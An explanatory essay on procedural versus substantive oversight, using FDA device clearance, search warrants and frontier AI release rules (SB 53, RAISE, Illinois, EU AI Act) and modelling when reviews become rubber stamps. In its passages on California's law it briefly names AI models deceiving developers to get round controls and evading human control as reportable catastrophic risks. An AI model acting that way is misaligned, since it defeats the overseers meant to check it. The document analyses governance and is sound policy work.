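# Procedural compliance review and substantive outcome review in overseeing AI deployment

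## The two kinds of review and how devices, warrants and AI models are approved

Procedural review and substantive review are two ways of overseeing decisions to allow something risky, such as the sale of a medical device, a police search of a home or the release of an AI model. In procedural review, the overseer checks that the applicant took the required steps and that the required documents exist. In substantive review, the overseer asks whether the device, search or model is itself safe, accurate or justified. Substantive review takes two forms. In merits review, the reviewer judges for themselves, before or after approval, whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In outcome review, the reviewer checks what happened in practice after approval.

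Procedural review takes few resources, and two people who review the same file will usually agree, but a complete file can still describe a dangerous device. Merits review can also fail if the reviewer stops reading the files. Either kind can become a rubber stamp, a review that approves sound and defective applications at about the same rate. Outsiders can't easily tell when this has happened, because a signature looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the file.

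The warrant that sent police to Breonna Taylor's home in Louisville, Kentucky, shows that the three reviews can reach very different results on a single application. It was a no-knock warrant, which lets officers enter without announcing themselves. The main procedural steps had been followed, since police had submitted an affidavit (a written statement under oath) and a judge had approved the request. On the merits, the application looks much worse. *Unwarranted Warrants* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) points out that the affidavit held little or no evidence that Taylor or her boyfriend, Kenneth Walker, was dangerous or inclined to destroy evidence, which is what a no-knock warrant requires. The judge reportedly signed five such warrants in twelve minutes. The paper adds that later investigations showed the officers who applied had lied under oath, which a judge could have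 missed even after reading the affidavit carefully.

Outcome review starts from the night of 13 March 2020, when seven officers broke down the door and shot Taylor dead. She was not a suspect in the investigation behind the search. Her death led the US Department of Justice to examine the Louisville police, and it found systematic problems with warrants that lacked probable cause. But her death alone does not show whether the approval was at fault. Walker had fired at the officers as they came in, and a federal judge later ruled that his actions, rather than the warrant, had caused her death. A sound approval can still lead to harm and an unsound one may not, so judging a reviewer by outcomes usually takes many cases.

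Real regimes mix procedural, merits and outcome review, mostly for practical reasons. Merits review takes expertise and hours on every file. Outcome review requires little from the applicant at the start, but its information arrives only after the harm, and a rare catastrophe may provide it only once. Procedural review produces the record that the other two depend on. For example, a court can hold an officer to a sworn statement only if one exists. Procedural and merits review are also harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. "The file contains a test report" is a procedural finding and "the test report supports the claim" is a merits finding, but a tired reviewer can settle for the first in place of the second, and the file won't show it.

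### How a medical device gets 510(k) clearance

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate device.

The maker chooses the predicate and sends the FDA a submission at least 90 days before it plans to start selling the device. The submission describes the device's intended use, design, materials and labelling, and includes any laboratory tests or software records that support the comparison. Only a minority of submissions include clinical data. The FDA's first step is almost purely procedural review. Staff check that the file is complete, normally within 15 days, and put it on hold if parts are missing.

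A reviewer then compares the new device with the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If they also have the same technology, the new device is equivalent. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker's data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If the reviewer finds gaps, the FDA pauses the review and asks for more information, and the maker can answer or withdraw. The FDA ends the process with a letter that either clears the device as equivalent or states that it is not equivalent. A maker that fails can try other routes, including premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device is safe and effective in its own right.

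So 510(k) clearance does include merits review, but only by comparing the device with an earlier one, called a predicate. The US Supreme Court observed in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the process focuses on equivalence rather than safety. A chain of predicates can lead back to a product on sale before 1976, when Congress created the system, and nobody may ever have reviewed that first product for safety. The defence of the arrangement is that years of ordinary use are evidence too, and that it would be wasteful to demand the proof again for a familiar product. That seems right where someone has collected the evidence from those years of use. It is less convincing because a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled can still serve as a predicate. The statute excludes only devices that the FDA itself removed from the market or that a court found to be in breach.

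After clearance, evidence of problems with a device comes from adverse event reports and recalls. A maker must tell the FDA, generally within 30 days, when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. Hospitals have their own reporting duties. These reports go into a public database, and their quality depends on a nurse or an engineer noticing the problem and attributing it to the device. A recall is a stronger signal. It is the correction or removal of a marketed device because the device is defective or breaks the rules. Makers start most recalls, and the FDA sorts them into three classes, with Class I for devices that could well cause serious injury or death. A device can be recalled without having injured anyone, for example because its label is wrong.

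### How police get a search warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution allows warrants only on probable cause, supported by oath. De Figueiredo and colleagues describe the usual view that a warrant is a check largely because an officer must make the case in an affidavit to a "neutral and detached magistrate", who can refuse or narrow the request. The phrase comes from a 1948 Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the amendment's protection lies in having such a magistrate, rather than an officer caught up in "ferreting out crime", draw the inferences from the evidence.

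To issue a warrant, a judge must find probable cause, which the Supreme Court described in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) as a fair probability that evidence of a crime will be found in a particular place. On paper, then, every warrant application gets merits review, and in this respect the process is more demanding than the one for devices. But the judge hears only one side, normally working from the facts the officer chose to include, and the person whose home would be searched does not know of the application. The rule also sets no minimum time for the judge's review. De Figueiredo and colleagues examined more than 33,000 applications from Utah's electronic warrant system and found that judges approved nearly all of them, and did so quickly.

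Officers then carry out the search, which federal rules require them to do within 14 days. Afterwards they file a return with the court, reporting the search and listing what they seized. With enough returns, an outcome review could calculate a hit rate, the share of searches that find the evidence sought. But a judge who receives a return has no duty to compare it with the affidavit and check whether the officer's prediction was correct.

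The later challenge in court is a second round of merits review, but it reaches only some cases. A defendant can ask the court to exclude the evidence. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the defendant can also attack the truth of the affidavit, but must first make a substantial showing that the officer lied or was reckless about the facts and that the warrant depended on the falsehood. Even when a warrant is defective, *United States v. Leon* (1984) often lets prosecutors use evidence that officers gathered in reasonable reliance on a judge's approval. The court can therefore decide whether the officers reasonably trusted the judge without deciding whether the judge was right. If the police search someone's home, find nothing and bring no charge, that person has no evidence to exclude and would have to sue for damages instead.

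### How a company releases a frontier AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In the United States, the developer decides whether to release it, so the applicant and the approver are the same company, though different people within it may fill the two roles.

The process starts with a frontier safety framework, the company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards those capabilities require. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. As a model nears completion, staff test its capabilities, such as whether it can break into computer systems, and compare the results with the framework's thresholds. If the model crosses a threshold, it needs the matching safeguards before the company proceeds.

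In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra had met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. The company wrote that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover unknown security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without a human directing each step. OpenAI had earlier judged only that the model might reach that level, and it changed its view after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations. The designation meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards. This was merits review, because OpenAI weighed evidence and reached a conclusion that placed a burden on the company, but OpenAI was reviewing its own model.

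The safeguards differ by stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sealed-off computing environments during research, alignment tests (which check whether the model pursues the aims its developers intend) and close monitoring once staff use the model internally, and protections against misuse and misbehaviour at scale once the public has it. At release the company publishes a system card, which summarises the tests and safeguards. Some companies also publish a risk report, a written argument, with evidence, about how much risk their models pose.

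These documents suit different kinds of review. A reader can check a system card for missing items, but a merits reviewer needs an argument to challenge. The most developed form is the safety case, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes as a comprehensive, structured argument about risk, based on evidence, of the kind other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation to be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It treats the full safety case as an aspiration and concedes that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A rule that only demanded a safety case would still be procedural unless it also required someone to judge whether the argument holds.

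The company can also change the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold (Hugging Face is a site where developers share AI models). Such revisions are often made in good faith, because a policy written before a capability exists will get some things wrong. In this case the company also took on a real burden, since the new monitoring alone added about 20% in computing overhead. But a device maker cannot redefine substantial equivalence while the FDA is reviewing its file, and an officer cannot change the standard for probable cause. An AI company can move an inconvenient threshold, and an outsider who checks only for compliance will then find that the company complied.

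### What California's SB 53 requires

California turned these voluntary frameworks into a legal duty with Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, includes the full text as *California SB 53* (2025). The act's heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

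Such a company must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using its models internally. The company must publish the revised framework, with a justification, within 30 days of making a material change.

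Developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the time they release it. A large developer's report must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

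The law leaves nearly all of the framework's content to the company. It requires thresholds without saying where they should lie, and it requires a review of whether mitigations are adequate without defining "adequate". No official approves the framework or the release. A company could therefore release a dangerous model and still comply if it set its thresholds very high. The law also appears to reward vague drafting, because a company that made many exact promises could break the law by missing one of them, even if its model were safe. Critics have since alleged breaches of this kind.

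Ziosi and colleagues (2026) offer one reply to this worry in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules written too early may lock in bad policy, but waiting too long leaves people exposed. They say SB 53 leaves the design of the practices to the companies, which hold much of the expertise, and lets government verify the companies' claims so that later laws can rest on better evidence. They also say California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. The statute also goes beyond procedure in one place, by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A court could hardly apply that rule without examining the evidence behind a claim. However, the rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, and the chapter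 gives no state body the power to test a model itself.

SB 53 requires developers to report only a narrow set of outcomes. A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count: unauthorised access to, or theft of, model weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Only the last can apply before someone is harmed, so a developer whose model weights are stolen has nothing to report under the first kind if nobody is hurt. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the public will get anonymised yearly totals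 from January 2027.

Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state Attorney General can sue. For the smallest company that the law counts as large, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The law also protects whistleblowers, which may matter more than the fine because staff are best placed to know whether the company did what it promised in its framework.

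### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law, covering the same ten subjects and defining catastrophic risk the same way. But it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for violations after the first. It also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, so New York could tighten the requirements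 later without a new statute.

Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring a yearly outside audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but the framework and audit duties start a year later. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company, and the company may not tie payment to the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit, and expects auditors to test judgements about model safety and whether mitigations work. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a narrower task, which is to report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the section, describe any material deviations and assess internal controls. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights'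 *Show Your Work* (2026) also describes the audit as confirming that companies meet their own standards. This is procedural review by an outsider with access to unredacted documents. It should catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run, but the auditor does not have to judge whether the promised tests were good ones.

The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. All providers must produce technical documentation. Those whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 computing operations, must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Companies that follow a voluntary code of practice also send a framework and a model report to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies write these documents themselves, but the Act also allows the Commission to evaluate models itself, demand changes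 and fine providers. It set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. The Act thus gives a public body a legal basis for merits review after release, which the three state laws do not.

| Regime | What the reviewer checks | Who checks | Standard | What comes back after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Completeness of the file, then the comparison with a predicate | FDA staff | Substantial equivalence | Adverse event reports, recalls |
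| Search warrant | A sworn affidavit | A judge, and sometimes a later court | Probable cause | The return and its inventory, motions to exclude evidence |
| Company framework alone | Capability tests and safeguards | The developer, with outside evaluators if it invites them | Thresholds the developer wrote | The developer's own monitoring |
| California SB 53 | Publication, truthfulness, compliance with the framework | The Attorney General, using reports and whistleblowers | The developer's framework and the statute's list of subjects | Incident reports in 15 days, summaries of internal-use risk |
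| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California, in more detail | A state office and the Attorney General | As in California, plus any rules the office adopts | Incident reports in 72 hours, summaries of internal-use risk |
| Illinois (audits from 2028) | As in California, plus internal controls | An independent auditor each year, and the Attorney General | Substantial compliance with the statute, including the developer's framework | Incident reports in 72 hours, audit reports |
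| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Documentation, evaluations, risk reduction | The Commission's AI Office | Duties in the Act, with the code of practice as one way to meet them | Serious incident reports, the Commission's own evaluations |

Congress may still change the American rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), relaying a Reuters report from September, describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block models it judged unsafe. The draft would also override state AI laws. To block a model, a federal official would have to decide whether it is safe, a judgement that California, New York and Illinois all leave to the developer.

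## What theory predicts about when a check of documents finds failures

An FDA reviewer, a judge and an AI company's safety staff have the same statistical problem as a doctor reading a blood test. They will miss some of the bad cases and wrongly stop some of the good ones, and they usually don't find out which decisions were wrong.

Three numbers describe such a review. The defect rate, p, is the share of applications that are defective, meaning that the device really is unsafe, the search unjustified or the AI model more dangerous than its developer claims. (A missing page is not a defect in this sense.) The detection rate, d, is the share of defective applications that the review stops or sends back. The false refusal rate, f, is the share of sound applications that it stops. The share of approved applications that are still defective is then

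p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the defective applications that slip through, and the denominator is everything the review approves.

Suppose that 1% of applications are defective, and that a reviewer catches 60% of those and wrongly refuses 1% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 applications, the reviewer refuses 60 of the 100 defective ones and 99 of the 9,900 sound ones. So 98.4% of applications are approved, and 0.41% of those are defective. A reviewer who refused 1.6% of applications at random would have the same approval rate, but 1% of the approved applications would be defective, the same as with no review.

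| Out of 10,000 applications, 100 of them defective | Working check (d = 60%, f = 1%) | Rubber stamp (refuses 1.59% at random) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 9,841 | 9,841 |
| Defective among the approved | 40 (0.41%) | about 98 (1%) |
| Refused | 159 | 159 |
| Defective among the refused | 60 (38%) | about 2 (1%) |

When d equals f, the formula reduces to p, and the review is a rubber stamp in an exact sense. Even a careful review can be a rubber stamp. If a clerk finds every missing page in every file, but dangerous and safe devices are equally likely to have a page missing, then d equals f and the clerk's work does nothing for safety. Procedural review works only to the extent that dangerous products are more likely than safe ones to have faulty paperwork.

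### What an approval rate leaves open

The approval rate alone does not determine the detection rate. If 1% of applications are defective, a reviewer who catches every defect and wrongly refuses 0.6% of the sound applications has a refusal rate of 1.59%. A reviewer who catches no defects and wrongly refuses about 1.6% of the sound applications has the same refusal rate.

A high approval rate can show that a review missed most defects, if the defect rate is known from another source. A reviewer can't catch more defective applications than they refuse, so d, the share of defective applications caught, can be no higher than the refusal rate divided by p, the share of applications that are defective. If 10% of applications were defective, a reviewer who refused 1.59% of all applications caught at most 16% of the defective ones. This limit holds only if refusals include applications that the reviewer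 sent back for repair. Much of the FDA's effect on a device may come through its requests for more information, which a count of final refusals would miss.

The selection effect makes approval rates even harder to interpret, because applicants who expect a careful reviewer fix or drop their weak cases before filing. Suppose 500 of 10,000 draft applications are defective and applicants repair 400 of them for this reason. The reviewer then receives 100 defective files and, as before, stops 60. The review has removed 460 defects, but its records show only 60 of them and an approval rate of 98.4%.

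Defenders of a review with a very high approval rate often argue that applicants repair their drafts because they expect them to be reviewed. The argument is fair but has limits. Applicants will keep repairing their drafts only while they believe that someone reads them. They also repair what they expect the reviewer to notice, so the remaining defects are the hardest to see. If the reviewer works from a checklist, the easiest repair may be to change the file and leave the device as it was.

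In the table, 38% of refused files are defective under the working check and 1% under the rubber stamp, so an investigator could tell the two apart by re-checking a few dozen refusals. Re-checking approved files takes more work, because 1,000 of them would contain about four defective files under the working check and ten under the rubber stamp. Both methods need someone who can recognise a defect, which the original reviewer may have been unable to do.

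### Three conditions for a procedural check to work

A procedural reviewer examines the record of a step, not the defect, so the check can stop a defective application only if the step lowers the risk, the record is accurate and the reviewer can refuse the application. Failures at each stage combine, so the check can miss many defects even when each stage usually works. Suppose 80% of defects come from a skipped step, the record shows the omission in 80% of those cases, and the reviewer acts on 80% of the recorded omissions. The check then catches 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of defects.

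Meat inspection shows how much a check of documents depends on choosing steps that affect the outcome. US inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff". This direct review of the merits was close to useless against bacteria, which nobody can see or smell. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes the system that the Department of Agriculture added in 1996, called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant must list the hazards at every stage of processing, identify the points where it can control them and set a limit for each point. It must then monitor those limits, correct any breach and keep records. Inspectors can review the plan and the records, and they can also take their own samples. For bacteria, a check of a plant's records could well find a larger share of failures than an expert examining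 the carcass.

Other steps do nothing for safety. The safety researcher David Provan uses the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and roles that exist in the name of safety but may not make the work safer. Provan (2020), in *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, adds that clutter can increase risk through the attitudes it creates in the people who have to comply with it. A reviewer who enforces a useless step perfectly will stop applicants who are careless or busy, but will stop dangerous ones only by chance.

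The record can be missing or wrong. Missing records are the easier problem because a procedural check is good at finding gaps, though they may be a large problem in AI. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that developers often regard documentation as slow and optional in a fast-moving industry, and that poor logging and incomplete records make AI systems hard to audit. A wrong record is a much harder problem for a procedural reviewer. Sometimes the applicant has lied, as the officers did in the affidavit for the warrant to search Breonna Taylor's home, but a record can also be wrong when nobody has lied.

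The loss of a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, is the best-known example. It caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, later told the nuclear industry in a speech that leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe, and that the deeper causes included design flaws some 30 years old. Outside contractors had prepared a safety case for the aircraft in 2004 and 2005. Haddon-Cave (2017) said that it amounted to a great deal of paper declaring the aircraft safe "when manifestly it was not", and that it missed obvious risks. An official who checked only whether the Nimrod had a safety case would have found no failure.

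Even when the step is sound and the record is true, the reviewer must be able to stop the applicant or penalize it for going ahead. Coglianese and Lazer model this as a firm's choice in two stages. The firm first decides whether to pay to write a plan, and faces a penalty if it has none. It then learns how much it would gain or lose by carrying out the plan, and faces a separate penalty if it doesn't carry it out. Some firms would plan even without a rule. For example, a firm that sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million will plan as long as planning costs less than $100,000.

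The same model also predicts that some firms will write plans they don't follow. Suppose that a plan costs $50,000 to write, that having none brings an expected penalty of $200,000, and that ignoring one brings an expected penalty of $100,000. If the safety measures in the plan would cost the firm a net $1 million, its cheapest course is to write the plan and ignore it, for a total of $150,000. A reviewer who asks for the plan will find it complete. Massachusetts's Toxic Use Reduction Act allows something similar. Coglianese and Lazer explain that large users of toxic chemicals must plan to reduce their use and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan, but they need not follow it, and the public can't see it. The law's supporters hoped that planning would reveal savings, which is reasonable for firms that have large savings to find, but planning alone gives firms no reason to adopt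 safety measures that would cost them money overall.

### How a review turns into a rubber stamp

Some of the pressure comes from the rarity of defects. In the worked example, 99 of the 159 refusals were mistakes, so an applicant who complained about a refusal would be right more often than not. If applicants improved and the defect rate fell to 0.1%, about 94% of refusals by an equally skilled reviewer would be mistakes. A reviewer who learns from complaints will refuse less often, which will reduce both false refusals and the detection rate. Rare defects may also be harder to notice, a possibility that experiments on rare targets have tested.

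Workload has the same effect. Managers see a backlog immediately but may never hear about a wrong approval, so they nearly always demand speed. Files also tend to grow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), a law article on how courts and Congress oversee US agencies, describes how each failure of oversight leads to new requirements on top of the old ones. Its example is a recent revision of the US air quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble, under a statute that asks for a "concise general statement". If a file doubles in length and the reviewer's hours stay fixed, the reviewer has half as much time for each page and must skip pages or read faster.

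Many reviewers also depend on the applicant for a salary, a fee or the facts. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that workplace safety professionals concentrated on administrative and social tasks and on showing that safety work was going on, and that they often could not state what a task was for. When their advice conflicted with line managers' aims, the managers' aims came first. Outside reviewers face a similar conflict if the applicant pays them, which experiments on auditors' pay have examined. Holden Karnofsky of the AI company Anthropic has described distorted incentives around AI companies' safety policies. Dependence on the applicant for facts is harder to remove, because even a judge with a secure salary sees only what the officer chose to put in the affidavit.

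A check can also survive, and even spread, because it displays responsibility. The accounting scholar Michael Power developed this idea in the 1990s, when audits were expanding from company accounts to hospitals, universities and government. Verma and colleagues quote his description of audit as "an active process of making things auditable". An auditor can't easily inspect good teaching or good medicine, so the organisation creates records and internal controls that an auditor can inspect. The audit then covers the controls, and people start to treat a clean result as a judgement of the work itself. Maltby opens a critique, *There is no such thing as audit society*, by acknowledging that Power's phrases "audit society" and "audit explosion" became very popular. Their popularity is weak evidence for his account, which explains how an audit can stop reflecting the quality of the work better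 than it explains how often this happens.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, found the most systematic evidence in American workplaces. US civil rights law forbids discrimination at work but leaves unclear what an employer must do to comply. Employers responded with anti-harassment policies, evaluation systems and grievance procedures. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, argues that these structures first became symbols of compliance inside organisations, and that judges then came to see them the same way. The regulated firms had in effect helped write the standard that courts applied to them, which Edelman called "legal endogeneity".

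*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) analysed a representative sample of federal opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when judges treated the existence of an employer's compliance structures as a sign of fairness without examining whether they worked. The study can't fully separate cause from effect, because judges may rely on a company's policies most readily when the employee's evidence is weak. But it does show that some judges who could have reviewed the merits settled for a procedural finding.

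In a review of Edelman's *Working Law* (2016), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec identifies three conditions that lead to symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries such as lawyers who interpret the law for firms. Krawiec had financial regulation in mind, but frontier AI seems to fit at least as well. SB 53 leaves "adequate" undefined, and nobody has a direct measure of catastrophic risk. Edelman points out that virtually all companies now have anti-discrimination policies, while women and minorities remain underrepresented and tend to earn less. This shows that the policies are not sufficient, but not that they achieve nothing, since nobody knows what the same companies would look like without them.

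Researchers on industrial safety independently reached a similar conclusion. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish the activities an organisation carries out in the name of safety from the prevention of injury. Injury prevention is extremely hard to demonstrate, so organisations offer evidence of activity instead. Rae and Provan see this as more than simple hypocrisy, because an organisation that did no visible safety work could not persuade its stakeholders that it was doing enough, and would have to stop operating. The activity therefore has a function even when it prevents no injuries, which helps explain why it is so hard to abolish.

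The most dangerous result is a safety activity that reassures people without justification, which *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) calls "probative blindness". The Nimrod safety case is an example. *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the consultancy Risktec's summary of the official review, recounts that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a tick-box exercise. If everyone is already sure of the answer, an analysis can only confirm it, and its detection rate is zero however much work goes into it. One practical test of whether an analysis is a check is to ask, before it starts, whether anyone can name a finding that would ground the aircraft.

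Most of this evidence comes from failures, so it probably makes procedure look worse than it is. When a safety case leads an engineer to move a hot pipe, there is no crash, and so no inquiry to record that the check worked. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, note that organisations rely heavily on safety audits but that researchers have done comparatively little work on how well the audits perform. The theory establishes that ordinary pressures on honest people can produce empty checks, but we can't use it to estimate what share of checks are empty.

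### The case for checking procedure

Applicants can read a procedural rule in advance and know what will satisfy it. This predictability helps a small device maker decide whether to invest, and it protects applicants from a reviewer's whims. Merits review is less predictable because competent experts disagree.

Procedural review also doesn't require expertise, which most overseers lack. While the Supreme Court was considering *Chevron*, a 1984 case about air pollution rules, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo, who retells the remark, argues that a court can judge whether the agency validated a model of how pollution spreads, tested it and monitored its performance, but not whether the model uses the right parameters. Without procedural review, such a case would probably get no review.

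Coglianese and Lazer explain when a regulator should settle for rules about process. They divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and a rule can apply at any of these stages. The regulator can require a hazard analysis and a written plan (management-based regulation), particular equipment (technology-based) or a result, such as emissions below a limit (performance-based). If the regulator can measure output easily, it should set a limit and let firms decide how to meet it. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, it can specify the technology. If it can do neither, management-based regulation has the best theoretical case, because firms know far more than the regulator about their own risks.

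Frontier AI appears to belong in that last group. Its technology changes quickly, which is enough for Coglianese and Lazer to count a sector as varied, even though there are only a few frontier developers and their methods have much in common. SB 53 follows Coglianese and Lazer's logic and goes further than the Massachusetts law, because companies must publish their frameworks and comply with them. Requiring companies to search for hazards can also be useful in itself. Managers often don't look for risks when they expect too little private benefit to justify the search, and some who are made to look will act on what they find.

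Coglianese and Lazer stress that these benefits are only potential. They depend on whether the regulator can make firms take the public goal seriously, both when they plan and when they carry out the plan. The record in environmental regulation is modest. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that such strategies can bring positive results and deserve more consideration, but are unlikely to bring results large or reliable enough to become the mainstay of environmental protection.

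### The case for checking substance

A procedural rule can only require steps that somebody has already thought of. People who write these rules usually work from past accidents, and a new technology has few of those. A merits reviewer can notice a hazard that the rules don't cover, such as a hot pipe close to a fuel leak. Merits review is also harder to satisfy with documents alone.

Merits review has considerable drawbacks. The reviewer needs expertise that may exist only inside the regulated firms, and applicants can't be sure in advance what will pass. An expert with strong opinions may also refuse many sound applications. Merits review can also narrow without anyone deciding that it should. Caputo observes that even when courts examine the substance of an agency's decision, they often ask whether it was plausible rather than whether it was correct.

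His own proposal tries to combine the two kinds of review for AI systems that government agencies use, for example to decide benefit claims. Each agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording a system's purpose, data, test results, known failures and later changes. Auditors would examine the system itself. Under "deference to audit", a court would presume that the technical side of the agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had completed the required audits, including independent verification. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the evaluations had missed. The court would be more sceptical of an agency without proper audits.

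Under this arrangement the court reviews procedure and the auditor reviews the merits, so the court's check is only as reliable as the auditor's. Caputo accepts that courts can't verify whether the documents are accurate or the procedures good enough, and he wants several other bodies to check these things. Agencies would have internal audit units, though these may miss the same problems as the teams they check. The Government Accountability Office and inspectors general would audit from outside, and a central office would review the highest-stakes systems. A formal presumption in favour of audited systems would make official the shortcut judges took in the employment cases, so the proposal depends heavily on challengers with the money and access to find flaws.

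Caputo also raises the objection that his plan adds procedure to a system that already has too much of it. He replies that one audit can cover thousands of decisions by the same AI system, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the amount of work it covers. He says the proposal fails if audit costs instead rise in step with the complexity of the models, which is a more testable claim than most in this literature.

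One of his safeguards against officials who accept whatever an AI system recommends is to monitor how often they override it. Like an approval rate, an override rate doesn't reliably show whether officials read the cases. An official may read every case and never override an excellent system, or may override 2% of cases at random without reading any. His other suggestion, to look for officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could read them, gives better evidence because no selection effect can explain that speed.

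### The limits of waiting for outcomes

Outcome review avoids the problem of relying on documents, since a device that injures patients has failed whatever its file contains. But it may reveal failures very late. The Nimrod's design flaws were about 30 years old when they first caused deaths, and by then the people who had approved the design could no longer learn from the mistake.

Harms are also hard to trace back to approvals. In the worked example, if one defective device in ten causes a reported injury within a year, and one sound device in a thousand does so through bad luck or misuse, 10,000 approvals would be followed by about 14 injuries under the working check and about 20 under the rubber stamp. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. So even 10,000 approvals from each reviewer, with a year of complete reporting, would not reliably show which one was reading the files.

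Reporting is rarely complete, and it tends to be less complete when someone's penalty depends on it. A firm penalized for each reported incident can reduce the number by making its products safer or by investigating complaints less eagerly, and the second is cheaper. People can also choose which outcome to count. A police force that wants a high hit rate could record a search as successful whenever officers find anything illegal, even if it isn't what they told the judge they expected to find.

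Rare disasters are the hardest to rule out from trials. If each trial fails with probability q, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − q)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any value of q that would make such a run less than 5% likely. For small q the expression is close to e^(−qn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the highest failure rate still compatible with the evidence is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if none fail, or about 47,000 if one does.

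Even these figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble future use, and if someone would notice a failure. The people who thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" relied on its clean record without doing this arithmetic, and an ageing aircraft changes from year to year. Frontier AI has far fewer trials if each release counts as one. A company that had released 50 models without a catastrophe could conclude only that the risk per release was below about 6%, and only if the next model resembled the last 50. Counting individual conversations gives far more trials, but it is little help in estimating a danger that appears only when a model gains a new capability or a skilled attacker finds a new method.

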